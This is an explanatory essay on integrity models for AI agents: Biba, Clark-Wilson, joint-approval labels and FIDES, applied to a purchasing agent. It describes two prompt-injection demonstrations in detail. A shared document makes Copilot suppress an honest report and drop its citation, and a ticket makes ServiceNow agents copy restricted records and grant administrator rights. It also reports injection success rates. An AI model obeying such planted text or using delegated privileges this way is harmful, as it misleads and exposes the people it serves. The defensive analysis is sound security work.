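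Other systems fit Biba's model less well. Narisetty and colleagues discuss Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of permissions. It doesn't track where the arguments came from, so what the agent has read doesn't lower its rights, much as under the ring policy. The researchers acknowledge that such checks only approximate Biba's rules. They suggest tracking the origins of each argument, but point out that software with access only to the tool calls can't determine how the model turned low-integrity text into a high-integrity request.

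Another design uses separate models for trusted and untrusted text. Biba's strict rules would forbid the model that reads the invoice from passing even a single number to the model that pays, because the number is still low-integrity data. Restricting the answer to a number keeps hidden instructions out, but the number can still be wrong. Letting it through amounts to endorsing it, which means treating it as high-integrity data.

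Narisetty and colleagues leave out Biba's invocation rule, under which a level-1 employee couldn't give orders to a level-2 agent. For a company worried about insiders, this is the biggest gap. They treat whatever the user types as high-integrity, so a dishonest salesperson can ask the agent to make a payment without having to plant a document. A more usable version of the rule would start the agent at the level of whoever is asking, so that a salesperson's agent could search and draft but never pay.

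Even then, in some tasks untrusted data must determine what the agent does, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if the sender of an email asks for one. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem in the area. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve each action, but they warn that users tire of approving actions and that an attacker can try to mislead the user as well as the model.

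## Clark and Wilson's model: checked procedures and two-person approval

Biba's rules keep a salesperson's false ticket from affecting a payment, but they also block honest tickets. Companies mainly fear fraud and error by authorized users. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued that a ranking of trust levels can't deal with those threats. Researchers held a three-day meeting in response that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

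### Two ideas from accounting

Clark and Wilson took two controls from bookkeeping. One is the *well-formed transaction*, in which people can change important records only through set procedures that keep the records consistent. For example, a bookkeeper enters every payment in two accounts, so a change to only one of them shows up when the books don't balance.

*Separation of duty* divides a job so that nobody can complete it alone. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Someone who could do all four could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrived.

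A company needs both controls because software can only compare records with other records. It can confirm that an order, a delivery note and an invoice all list 40 chairs, but somebody has to count the chairs in the warehouse. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) explains that a system normally can't check its data against the real world directly, so companies check it indirectly by giving each step to a different person.

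### The nine rules

The model divides data into two kinds. *Constrained data* is what the company wants to protect, such as the supplier list and the payment ledger. *Unconstrained data* is everything else, including anything a user types in. A *verification procedure* checks that constrained data is in a valid state, for example that the ledger balances. A *transformation procedure* is a program that changes constrained data from one valid state to another.

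People have to examine the procedures to check that the five certification rules (C) are met. The system applies the four enforcement rules (E) each time someone uses it.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must correctly establish whether constrained data is valid |
| C2 | Each transformation procedure must turn valid data into valid data, for the particular data it is certified to handle |
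| C3 | The list of who may do what must separate duties |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure must log enough to reconstruct what it did, and nobody may rewrite the log |
| C5 | A procedure that accepts unconstrained data must handle every possible input safely, by either producing valid data or rejecting the input |
| E1 | Only certified procedures may change constrained data |
| E2 | A user may run a procedure only on the data listed for that user and that procedure |
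| E3 | The system must confirm the identity of each user who runs a procedure |
| E4 | Only the certifier may change the lists, and the certifier may not run the procedure |

C5 is the rule that lets a company act on a ticket. Clark and Wilson treat raising the level of low-integrity data as a normal part of business and specify what kind of program may do it, whereas in Biba's model it is an exception to the rules.

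### Triples instead of levels

Each entry in the E2 list is a *triple* of user, procedure and data. Suppose the three finance staff are Ana, Ben and Cleo. With numbered levels, all three have level 2, so each of them can change anything at level 2. With triples, the company could have these two entries:

- (Ana, add supplier, supplier list)
- (Ben, approve payment, payment ledger)

Ana can't approve payments and Ben can't add suppliers, although the company trusts them equally.

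Some researchers replied that levels could do the same job if the company added compartments, such as one for suppliers and one for payments, and a few trusted programs. Nash and Poland answered with an example from a purchasing department where clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. In practice, officers help enter invoices when there is a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one, but no one does more than one step on the same invoice. Fixed compartments can't express this rule, because once officers may both enter and verify invoices, nothing stops one officer from doing both to the same invoice.

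Nash and Poland let people run a procedure on a record if they have permission for that type of procedure and have run no other procedure on that record. Each invoice carries a label with a space for every step, and the system fills in the name of whoever performs that step. During a lunch break, the only authorised person in the office may already have handled the invoice, and staff will borrow each other's passwords if the rules are too strict. Nash and Poland therefore let a second person repeat an earlier step and take over responsibility for it, which frees the first person to do the next step.

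### A payment procedure for the purchasing agent

In Clark and Wilson's terms, the ticket, the wiki page and the invoice are all unconstrained data. The agent can read them freely as long as it can't pay anyone itself. It fills in a form with the supplier, the amount, the invoice number and the order number, and a certified payment procedure does the rest:

1. It looks up the supplier on the supplier list and rejects the form if the supplier isn't there. It takes the bank account number from the list, never from the invoice or the agent.
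2. It finds the order and the record that the goods or work arrived, and rejects the form if they don't match.
3. It rejects any amount over $50,000 and any invoice that the company has already paid.
4. It asks for approval from someone in finance who neither requested the payment nor added the supplier.
5. It pays and writes the details to the log.

The amount on the invoice, which Biba's strict rules would have blocked, can get through because the procedure compares it with the order.

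The salesperson's false ticket for $40,000 passes step 1, because the friend is an approved supplier. It fails at step 2 if someone else has to confirm that the work took place. For services, though, the person who ordered the work is often the only one who knows whether it happened. If the salesperson can confirm the work, only the approver in step 4 can still question the ticket.

Step 4 also needs more than Nash and Poland's rule, which applies to one record at a time. Ana could add a cousin's company to the supplier list and then approve a payment to it without handling the same record twice. To prevent this, the procedure has to label the payment with the name of whoever added the supplier.

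The agent can bypass these checks if it has another way to pay. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, found such a gap in OpenCode, a coding agent whose Plan mode restricts ordinary file editing. The agent could still run shell commands in that mode, so it could achieve the same 537 outcomes as in the normal mode without anyone else's approval. A purchasing agent with a payment procedure should therefore not also have the password to the bank's website.

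Some tasks involve several changes that make sense only together. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's actions into a transaction and holds back the irreversible ones until the whole transaction passes its checks. If the transaction fails, the system undoes the reversible actions.

### Can a language model be a certified procedure?

A company might want to skip the form and certify the agent itself as the payment procedure. C5 makes this very hard, because the certification must hold for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 inputs of just 20 tokens, and a ticket is usually much longer. Testing covers a tiny sample, and an attacker can search the rest for inputs the agent mishandles. Nobody has a method for proving that a large language model handles all of them correctly. Models can also be inconsistent on a single input. Jing (2026), in *Separation of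 Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that models told to require approval for dangerous actions often gave different verdicts when asked about the same case again.

No finance clerk could pass C5 either, but Clark and Wilson don't certify clerks. They treat clerks as users, whose mistakes the procedures have to handle. The usual reply to the objection gives the AI model a similar role, in which it proposes an action and certified code decides whether to carry it out.

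*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives every action a precondition and a postcondition, written in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model proposes an action, and a small program checks the precondition, carries out the action and checks the postcondition. *Tether* (2026) applies proof to the policy itself. For the policy in its experiments, a Lean proof shows that seven safety properties hold after any sequence of permitted actions, however long. *Tether* uses a language model to search for the proof, which is safe because Lean rejects incorrect proofs.

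Banks were using a version of this arrangement in 1990. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a handheld device that produced codes to authenticate payment instructions. A clerk typed in the payment without logging in, which breaks E3. Two officers then logged in and checked the details on the screen. Both had to approve before the device would produce an eight-digit code for the recipient to check. Several thousand of the devices were in use, and auditors accepted them. The clerk's identity didn't matter much because the officers were answerable for the clerk's work. A model that drafts payments could take the clerk's place without anybody having to certify it.

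This reply works only if the certified code is right. A model can turn the company's written purchasing policy into rules, but it can also get those rules wrong. *NOMOS* (2026) treats such rules as untrusted input and checks them before enforcing them. Without one of the checks, the rules let attacks succeed in 14.3, 2.1 and 7.3 percent of cases on three sets of tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The complete system also blocked legitimate work. The success rate fell by a small and statistically uncertain amount on travel and banking tasks, but by 76 percentage points on tasks in the chat program Slack.

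Certified code can check whether an amount matches an order, but not whether a consultant's report was worth paying for. If the form has a box for "work satisfactory" and the model ticks it after reading the ticket, the payment still depends on an uncertified judgement. It would be better to leave that box to a person.

### A label for joint approval

A writer set such as {Ana, Ben} means that Ana or Ben could have written the data, but it can't express that both of them checked it. *Disjunction Category Labels* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2011) describes a format that can. The integrity part of each label is a logical formula made from names, "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). Ana ∨ Ben means the same as the writer set, while Ana ∧ Ben means that both people vouched for the data. The label True means that nobody in particular vouched for it, as with text from the open internet.

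Data with label *I*₁ may go to a place that requires *I*₂ only if the first formula logically implies the second:

*I*₁ ⟹ *I*₂

Data from Ana and Ben jointly can go wherever Ana's data can, but data from Ana alone can't be used where joint approval is required. When software combines two pieces of data, the result has the label *I*₁ ∨ *I*₂, just as writer sets merge. If Ana endorses data with label *I*, the label strengthens to Ana ∧ *I*.

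Suppose every payment needs the approval of any two of the three finance staff. The requirement is:

(Ana ∨ Ben) ∧ (Ana ∨ Cleo) ∧ (Ben ∨ Cleo)

Each person's name is missing from one of the brackets, so nobody can satisfy all three alone, but any two people can.

| What happens | Label on the payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts a payment from the ticket and the invoice | True | Refused |
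| Ana endorses the draft | Ana | Refused, because (Ben ∨ Cleo) is not satisfied |
| Ben endorses the same draft | Ana ∧ Ben | Allowed |
| Instead, the agent combines a note from Ana with a note from Ben | Ana ∨ Ben | Refused, because only (Ana ∨ Ben) is satisfied |

A writer set could at best label both of the last two rows {Ana, Ben}, although two people checked the same payment only in the third row. Merged code that a second engineer has reviewed could likewise carry the label author ∧ reviewer.

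The formula contains fixed names, so it doesn't automatically exclude whoever added the supplier. If Ana added the supplier, the payment procedure has to require Ben ∧ Cleo instead.

Joint approval also requires that the data can't change between signatures. If the agent could raise the amount after Ana endorsed the draft, the label would still include her name. According to the documentation for the library that implements these labels, Hackage's *lio-0.11.7.0*, a label on data that can't change records who endorsed it, while a label on data that can change gives the authority needed to modify it. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, ties each approval of a program to that program's exact bytes and lets nobody both write a program and run it.

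An independent data source can take the place of the second person. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) lets a value from an untrusted source determine a payment if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as an internal registry and the bank. Several copies of one web page don't count. The user can also authorise the payment directly, but that authorisation works only once and only for that exact payee and amount. This would work well for a supplier's new account number. It does little to stop a dishonest salesperson, though, because the system accepts whatever the user types without a second source.

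### Language-Based Agent Control

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses these labels in a working agent system called ELBA. The model writes its actions as a program in Haskell, a language that can strictly limit what a program does, such as whether it may write files. ELBA checks every program before running it, so it doesn't need to certify the model. If a check finds errors, ELBA returns them to the model for another try. The researchers prove that whatever the language guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call the model. The proof makes no assumptions about the model's behaviour, so the guarantees hold even if an attacker controls the model completely.

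Labels that depend on what the agent reads need further checks while the program runs, and ELBA uses the existing Haskell library for those. In one example, a program fetches data from phony.com, and the program's integrity label drops to "phony.com", as in Biba's low-water mark policy but with names instead of levels. When the program then tries to write to a place that requires the user's integrity, the library stops it.

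Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on 21 Slack tasks from AgentDojo. The four models they used resisted all the planted attacks even without a policy, so the researchers simulated a model that always obeys them. Whenever a sub-agent received text containing an attack, they removed the real task and left only the attacker's text. Without a policy, up to 42 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With a policy, none succeeded in 735 runs per model. But the policy also stopped legitimate work. Under attack, the models completed the task in 294 to 351 runs with the policy, compared with 494 to 558 without it. With no attack, they completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with the policy and 14 to 18 without it.

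The labels in these examples name single sources, such as a website or the user, and none requires joint approval. The library supports joint approval, so a company could put the two-out-of-three formula on its payment tool. ELBA would then block any payment that two finance staff hadn't endorsed. It couldn't establish that the company owed the money, so the payment procedure would still have to compare the order and the delivery record.

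### Collusion and unread approvals

The label Ana ∧ Ben remains accurate even if Ana and Ben are stealing together. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people at random, so that "any proposed collusion is only safe by chance". In a related approach, the RGL250 divided up to 12 officers into a green team and a yellow team, required one approval from each, and let managers activate only one or two officers per team each day.

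Suppose there are six officers in each team and the managers draw one from each at random every morning. Two conspirators on opposite teams are both on duty with probability 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or about seven working days a year. That may be enough for them, because they can see who is on duty and wait. It's safer to draw the approvers after someone has proposed the payment. Then at least one honest officer sees the false payment in 35 out of 36 attempts. This protects a small finance team much less, because with only three staff, a random pair consists of the two conspirators a third of the time.

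Adding agents doesn't necessarily add a second approval. Chen and colleagues measured how many parties have to act together to achieve each of 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of passwords. In OpenAI's Codex, the main agent could start other agents with the same powers as its own, so each was another party that could act alone. In Google's Gemini CLI, turning on a model that reviews actions added a required party to nearly every outcome in most modes. These counts don't measure whether the parties judge independently, and a reviewing model that reads the same false ticket as the agent may well accept it too.

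Approvers can also approve without reading. The label records Ben's click whether or not he checked anything. Software often makes careful reading harder. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that asks its user to approve one long line of commands, which changes folders, edits a setting, runs a test script and saves the output. Many users will presumably approve it without reading it all.

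A purchasing agent could make this worse by summarising each payment for the approver. That summary is no more trustworthy than the ticket the agent read. The payment procedure should instead show Ben the order, the delivery record and the supplier's entry, taken directly from constrained data. The company could also reduce the number of payments he reads by waiving the second signature on small ones when all the records match, though a patient thief could keep every payment below the limit.

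## Two demonstrations: an employee misleads Microsoft 365 Copilot and ServiceNow's agents

Like finance staff approving a payment, an agent relies on records that other people wrote. Two published demonstrations show how an employee with ordinary access can exploit this. In 2024, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used a single shared document to get Microsoft 365 Copilot to give a sales director false figures. A year later, a security company used a single ticket to get ServiceNow's agents to copy a restricted record to a place where an unauthorized person could read it.

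### A false sales report

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions from a company's own files. It uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software looks up relevant documents before a language model writes the answer. The software splits each document into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the model's context. The answer goes through a compliance check before the user sees it.

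In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked what a dishonest employee could do to such a system. Their attacker could save a document on the company's shared drive and let colleagues read it. She couldn't type into anyone else's Copilot session, alter the model or break into the servers. The researchers chose an insider because they thought vendors were concentrating on outsiders.

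The experiment takes place in an invented company that sells fleece jackets. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a quarterly report with rising revenue of $11.1 million, $14.1 million and $25.3 million in three areas and a plan to expand into a fourth. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about jacket sales before deciding on strategy. Eve, a saleswoman who works under Alice, has no say in that decision but wants to damage the region's business. She saves a report with a very similar title, in which she lists falling revenue of $1.1 million, $4.1 million and $5.3 million and writes that the company is closing its operations there.

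This first attempt failed because Copilot told Bob that one document showed falling sales and another showed rising sales, named both authors, and linked to both files. Bob would presumably ask questions, and Eve would have to explain her report.

Eve then added a sentence telling Copilot that her report took precedence over all others. Copilot gave Bob only Eve's version and didn't mention Alice's report. The sentence had the same effect at the beginning, middle or end of the document. Copilot still linked to Eve's report, so Bob could have noticed who wrote it. When Eve also asked Copilot to omit the citation for privacy reasons, Copilot left out the link. Bob could refuse to trust any answer without a source, but Eve would still have made Copilot useless to him.

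In another variant, Eve marked her report as confidential. Copilot then refused to answer Bob's question about jacket sales, even though Alice's report contained the answer. Eve didn't need permission to change or delete Alice's report.

### What the researchers measured

RoyChowdhury and colleagues used the commercial version of Copilot with files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. They generated 100 to 500 honest documents on a topic and added either 1 or 10 percent as many malicious ones. Then they asked the same question repeatedly and timed how long the answer took to change.

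With 100 honest documents and 1 malicious one, Copilot began to ignore the honest documents after 74 seconds. With 500 honest documents and 50 malicious ones, it took 406 seconds. Removing the citation took between 213 and 687 seconds, or between 38 and 107 if the attacker had already got Copilot to ignore the other documents. The extra malicious files slowed the attack because Copilot had more to index, so on these figures the attacker had no reason to add many of them.

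The attack also took longer when the attacker had access to only half of the honest documents. With 500 honest documents and 5 malicious ones, the delay rose from 336 to 587 seconds. The researchers don't explain why.

These numbers all measure how quickly the attacks worked, not how often. The researchers list three or four wordings for each attack but give no success rate for any. The paper is also rough in places. One heading still contains a note that the section needs rewriting, and the printed answers pair Eve's falling percentages with Alice's dollar amounts, which may be a copying mistake.

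A success rate would matter less for Eve than for a stranger, though, because she could keep her draft private while she tested it. She could ask her own Copilot the question Bob was likely to ask, change the draft's wording until it worked, and only then share the file.

### Deleted reports and surviving copies

Copilot searches a stored index of the company's files, so it can keep using a file after someone deletes it. In the tests, a malicious report kept appearing in answers for about 42 seconds after deletion, with a link that no longer worked. If the attacker kept the file and removed only the false text, that text still affected answers for about 74 seconds. Legitimate documents remained in use longer, for 164 seconds after deletion. A confidential file that someone shared by mistake could therefore leak even if the owner deleted it before anyone opened it.

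Forty-two seconds doesn't help Eve much unless she knows when Bob will ask. She would also be easier to trace than the researchers suggest. Bob can't see who wrote a deleted file, but an administrator could find the file in SharePoint's recycle bin, where deleted files are normally kept.

If Bob, the executive sales director, pastes Copilot's answer into a planning memo, Eve's figures will remain there even if she deletes her report. Copilot may retrieve the memo when other people ask about jackets, and anyone who checks the source will find Bob's name. A label based only on edit permissions would give the memo the writer set {Bob}. Taint tracking would keep Eve in the set, but only if her label survives when Bob copies and pastes the text between windows.

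These results describe Copilot in 2024. Microsoft already offered Prompt Shield, a tool that scans retrieved documents for signs of an attack, but RoyChowdhury and colleagues warned that such detectors miss some attacks and block some legitimate files. Copilot remained vulnerable to planted text in 2025, when a flaw called EchoLeak let attackers extract company data without the victim doing anything (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

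Microsoft fixed that flaw. Its newer trusted-or-untrusted labels wouldn't help Bob if they marked every employee's files as trusted, because Eve's report would get the same label as Alice's. It is unclear whether Eve's wordings would still work on Copilot today.

### A ticket that borrowed an administrator's rights

ServiceNow's agents can act on their own, whereas Bob still had to act on what Copilot told him. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal tickets, and Now Assist is its family of AI agents. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security software for ServiceNow and similar products, published a test by Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research.

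Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One reads incident tickets in order to summarise and categorise them. The other can read, create and update records in many tables, including tickets. He also created an ordinary account that could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

1. From the ordinary account, Costello filed a ticket with instructions to agents in its description field.
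2. The administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, and the agent read the description.
3. The instructions told the agent to copy the text of a restricted ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself.
4. ServiceNow's software looked for a suitable agent and brought in the one that could edit records.
5. The restricted text appeared in the new ticket, where the ordinary account could read it.

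ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection stayed on throughout. With more complex instructions, Costello got an agent to give an ordinary account the administrator role, and on a system with email enabled, he could send records out of the company. The damage depended on which tools the agents in the group had.

AppOmni has a commercial interest in the problem. On 19 November, it announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors Now Assist agents for this kind of attack (AppOmni, 2025). Costello also gives no success rates and built the test system himself. But according to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security team didn't dispute what happened. The team replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated the documentation.

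### Default settings and the advice to change them

Three settings let the first agent find the second, and all three were on by default. The agents' language model has to support *agent discovery*, ServiceNow's name for the search in step 4, and both available models did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and the software automatically teams up agents that a company deploys in the same place, such as the default chat window. Each agent also has to be discoverable, which it becomes when it is published. AppOmni reports that most users, and even administrators, don't know about the components that search and delegate.

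ServiceNow's answer is defensible, since agents that can pass work to each other are more useful and each setting works as described. Costello agrees that the model had no bug. In an article by The Hacker News (2025), he calls the result "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". But a company could end up with this combination of settings without anyone choosing it. An administrator who publishes a harmless agent for sorting tickets has no obvious reason to think about which other agents it can call on, and better documentation helps only if the administrator reads it.

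AppOmni's main advice is to run powerful tools in supervised mode, in which the user reviews each action before it happens. The attacks worked only when the tools ran unsupervised. ServiceNow also has a setting, off by default, that makes an agent run all its tools unsupervised if even one of them is. AppOmni advises leaving it off. Like other approval steps, supervision can fail because the user may see nothing suspicious in a request to update one more ticket unless it shows where the new text came from.

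AppOmni also advises companies to divide agents into small teams, each with only the tools for one task. This seems the more dependable measure, because it works even when an attack fools both the model and the user. If the sorting agent can only set a ticket's category, a malicious ticket can at worst end up in the wrong one. But the agent also can't pass on legitimate work, so the administrator has to start the second agent by hand.

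### The reader's rights and the writer's words

By default, a Now Assist agent has the rights of the person who started it. This is usually a sensible rule, since it stops a salesperson's agent from reading the payroll. It causes trouble when someone with extensive rights asks an agent to read text by someone with few. The agent then acts with the reader's rights on the writer's words. (Attackers have used public issues on GitHub in the same way, and there the writer can be a complete stranger.)

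Security researchers use the term *confused deputy*, from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, for a program that is tricked into using its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. RoyChowdhury and colleagues apply the term to Copilot, but it fits ServiceNow better. The ordinary account couldn't open the restricted ticket, and the administrator's agents opened it on that account's behalf. Eve, by contrast, didn't need any of Bob's rights to mislead him, and could have emailed him the same false report. Copilot made her figures more credible, because Bob received them as the company assistant's answer and not as a surprising claim from a junior colleague.

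One remedy is to give the agent fewer rights. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of actions that person *x* may take. Now Assist gives the agent *R*(administrator). A stricter system would allow only the actions that both the administrator and the ticket's writer could take themselves:

*R*(administrator) ∩ *R*(writer)

This restriction would have stopped the copying, because the writer couldn't read the restricted ticket. It would also make the agent nearly useless for IT support, since people file tickets for things they can't do themselves. If the agent reads tickets from ten people, it keeps only the rights that all ten share with the administrator.

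An agent that acts with an employee's rights can also undermine a rule that two people must approve each payment. Suppose Ana in finance asks an agent to clear a queue of tickets, and the agent works under her account. If the agent can also approve payments, a salesperson could use a ticket to get it to approve one, and the log would show that Ana approved it. Approval should therefore require something the agent doesn't have, such as a code from Ana's phone.

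### False facts and planted instructions

Eve's first report contained only false facts, and her later versions added instructions. The first report failed because Copilot also found Alice's report, so its failure doesn't show that false facts alone are fairly harmless. If Alice had been late with her figures that quarter, Copilot would have had no other figures to compare with Eve's. RoyChowdhury and colleagues didn't test this situation, which must be common. Many facts in a company appear in only one document, such as the name of the person who can sign a particular contract.

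It can also be hard to tell a false fact from an instruction. One wording used in the Copilot tests was a claim that the attacker's report was the most recent and that other information was out of date. Legitimate documents often contain such claims. A new expenses policy normally states that it replaces the old one, and a good assistant should take that into account. But the finance department has authority over expenses, while Eve has none over Alice's sales report. An integrity label can record that difference, but a filter that looks only at the text can't detect it.

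A model also cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document. In an example from RoyChowdhury and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of last season's sales, written according to the company's tutorial on writing summaries.

Tickets make the distinction even less useful, because nearly every ticket asks for something. A dishonest employee could leave out the hidden instructions and write, "I've moved to the finance team and need access to the ledger." An agent that granted the access would be following an ordinary request. An injection filter would find nothing to flag, so someone has to check the claim with the finance team.

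### Labels and checks that would have worked

The two attacks need different checks, because one corrupted a belief and the other borrowed authority.

| | Copilot | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker could | Save and share a document | File a ticket |
| The attack changed | What a director believed | What agents did with an administrator's rights |
| Useful label | Everyone who could have written each report | Who wrote the ticket, and who may read each record |
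| Check | Take sales figures only from reports that sales managers alone can edit | Refuse administrator actions based on an ordinary user's text, and keep restricted text out of tickets that ordinary users can read |
| Honest work the check also stops | A salesperson's early warning that a big customer is returning its order | A new employee's proper request for access |

For Copilot, the check works best before the model reads anything. If the software leaves Eve's report out of the context, her instructions can't have any effect. A less strict version would let Copilot read everything and have ordinary software display the combined writer set, {Alice, Eve}, beside the answer. Eve's text couldn't remove that list, because the model doesn't write it, and Bob would see that someone unexpected might have influenced the figures. But the list wouldn't restore Alice's numbers, and if it had hundreds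 of names, he would soon stop reading it.

The stricter check could also exclude Alice's own report. She presumably gets her figures from salespeople, including Eve. If the software tracks those sources, it adds every salesperson to the report's writer set, and the check rejects the report. Alice would then have to endorse the finished report, and she should compare it with the sales ledger first.

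In the ServiceNow case, a rule that only protects important records from tampering would stop the agent from granting the administrator role, because an ordinary user's ticket isn't trusted enough to justify changing roles. But the rule would let the agent copy the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, because low-integrity text may enter a low-integrity record. To protect confidentiality, the software also has to compare who can read the restricted ticket with who can read the attacker's ticket. This comparison would sometimes block helpful copying too, such as when an administrator's agent finds the fix for a known fault in a restricted ticket and shares it with the next person who reports the fault.

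When one agent hands work to another, it also has to pass on the label. The agent that edited the records may never have read the malicious ticket, only a request from the agent that had. If the editing agent started with a clean label, neither check on the ticket's writer would work. Biba's invocation rule would forbid the hand-over itself.

### How often current models follow planted instructions

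Newer models resist planted instructions much better than older ones. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI system that generates attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 0.21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Cross reports October figures in which GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect attacks, so 2.87 percent succeeded. If the tests are comparable, a company that picks GPT-6 Sol over GPT-6 Astra accepts nearly fourteen times the risk per attack.

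OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so an outside test is better evidence. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tried 1,810 attacks on Astra with its safeguards on, with goals such as stealing data, destroying it or making unauthorised payments. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

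Gray Swan collected those attacks in public competitions earlier in 2026. In the competition whose results came out in March, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and no model withstood them all (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). People wrote these attacks before Astra came out, so an attacker who adapts to Astra would probably succeed more than 8.5 percent of the time. The attacker's skill also makes a big difference. Against the older GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and human attackers in 13 percent.

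Persistence matters as well. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of working, an employee who filed one malicious ticket a week for 50 weeks would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9979^50 ≈ 10%

Treating attempts as independent gives only a rough estimate. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt worked 17.8 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, when it operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded, but the measured figure was 78.6 percent, apparently because some situations were much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

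One of OpenAI's tests is fairly similar to the hand-over between ServiceNow's agents. It gave each model a browsing task and a simulated message board full of harmful instructions, such as to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs. Astra used the board in 27 percent of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in normal use would be far lower than 52 percent.

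These tests would count the ServiceNow attack as a success, but they would probably miss Eve's false report. OpenAI defines an indirect attack as an attempt to redirect the agent beyond what the user asked for, and Bob still got the sales figures he asked for.

OpenAI's workplace tests are a little more relevant to that problem, although they don't include false documents. OpenAI gives the model ambiguous instructions, files that are easy to confuse and complicated permissions, and counts how often it does something unintended. The rate was 18.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4 percent for Astra. The rates fell to 8.0 and 3.0 percent when OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, which relies on the model to recognise when it should ask. Even with the policy, Astra's rate for unauthorised transactions was 4.3 percent.

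## FIDES: tracking who could have written what the agent has read

Even GPT-6 Astra sometimes makes a transaction that nobody authorised, so a company that wants a guarantee has to check the agent's actions outside the model. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels everything an agent reads and checks the labels before each action. It starts from Biba's low-water mark and adds ways for an agent to use untrusted text without reading it. Microsoft (2026) has since released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The design allows labels that name every possible writer, but Costa and colleagues tested it only with labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted.

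### Two ways to order integrity labels

The simpler label has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). They are ordered T ⊑ U, which means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data is acceptable, but not the reverse. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the higher of their labels. This operation is written ⊔, so T ⊔ U = U.

The finer label is a writer set *W*, for which ⊑ means inclusion (⊆) and ⊔ means union (∪).

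The two-value label is a writer set with most of the detail removed. Suppose a company trusts a group *G* and marks data as T when everyone who could have written it belongs to *G*. The union of two sets lies inside *G* exactly when both sets do, so the software reaches the same answer whether it combines the names or the marks. The company can therefore drop the names without losing anything if it trusts only one group. But if it trusts finance for payments and the IT department for administrator rights, a single mark can't record both. A separate mark for each department would work, provided the company knows in advance which groups will matter.

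### The labelled loop

FIDES runs the usual agent loop and carries the labels along:

1. The developer's instructions and the user's request start out trusted by default.
2. When a tool reads stored data, its result gets the combined label of the call and the data. Each field can have its own label, so an email could have a trusted date and an untrusted body.
3. The software adds the result to the conversation and combines its label with the conversation's label.
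4. The model's reply gets the label of the whole conversation.
5. If the reply is a tool call, the software compares its label with the tool's policy and runs the call only if it complies.
6. Anything the tool writes also gets a label that covers the call and the data behind it.

After *k* tool results, the label of the conversation is:

ℓ = ℓ(request) ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₖ

If ℓ can take only two values, a single untrusted result makes it untrusted for the rest of the task. Step 6 works like Biba's low-water mark for objects, so a ticket that the agent edits after reading an invoice takes on the invoice's label.

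### The policy for consequential actions

A consequential call to a tool *f* may run only if the decision to call it and all of its arguments are trusted:

ℓ(*f*) ⊔ ℓ(*a*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(*a*ₙ) = T

A second policy covers tools that send data out, and requires that every recipient is allowed to read what the agent sends. Companies can combine the two policies, for example by allowing a message if the recipients are allowed to read it *or* if the decision to send it came from a trusted context. A user can then deliberately share a file with someone new, but a planted instruction can't make the agent do it.

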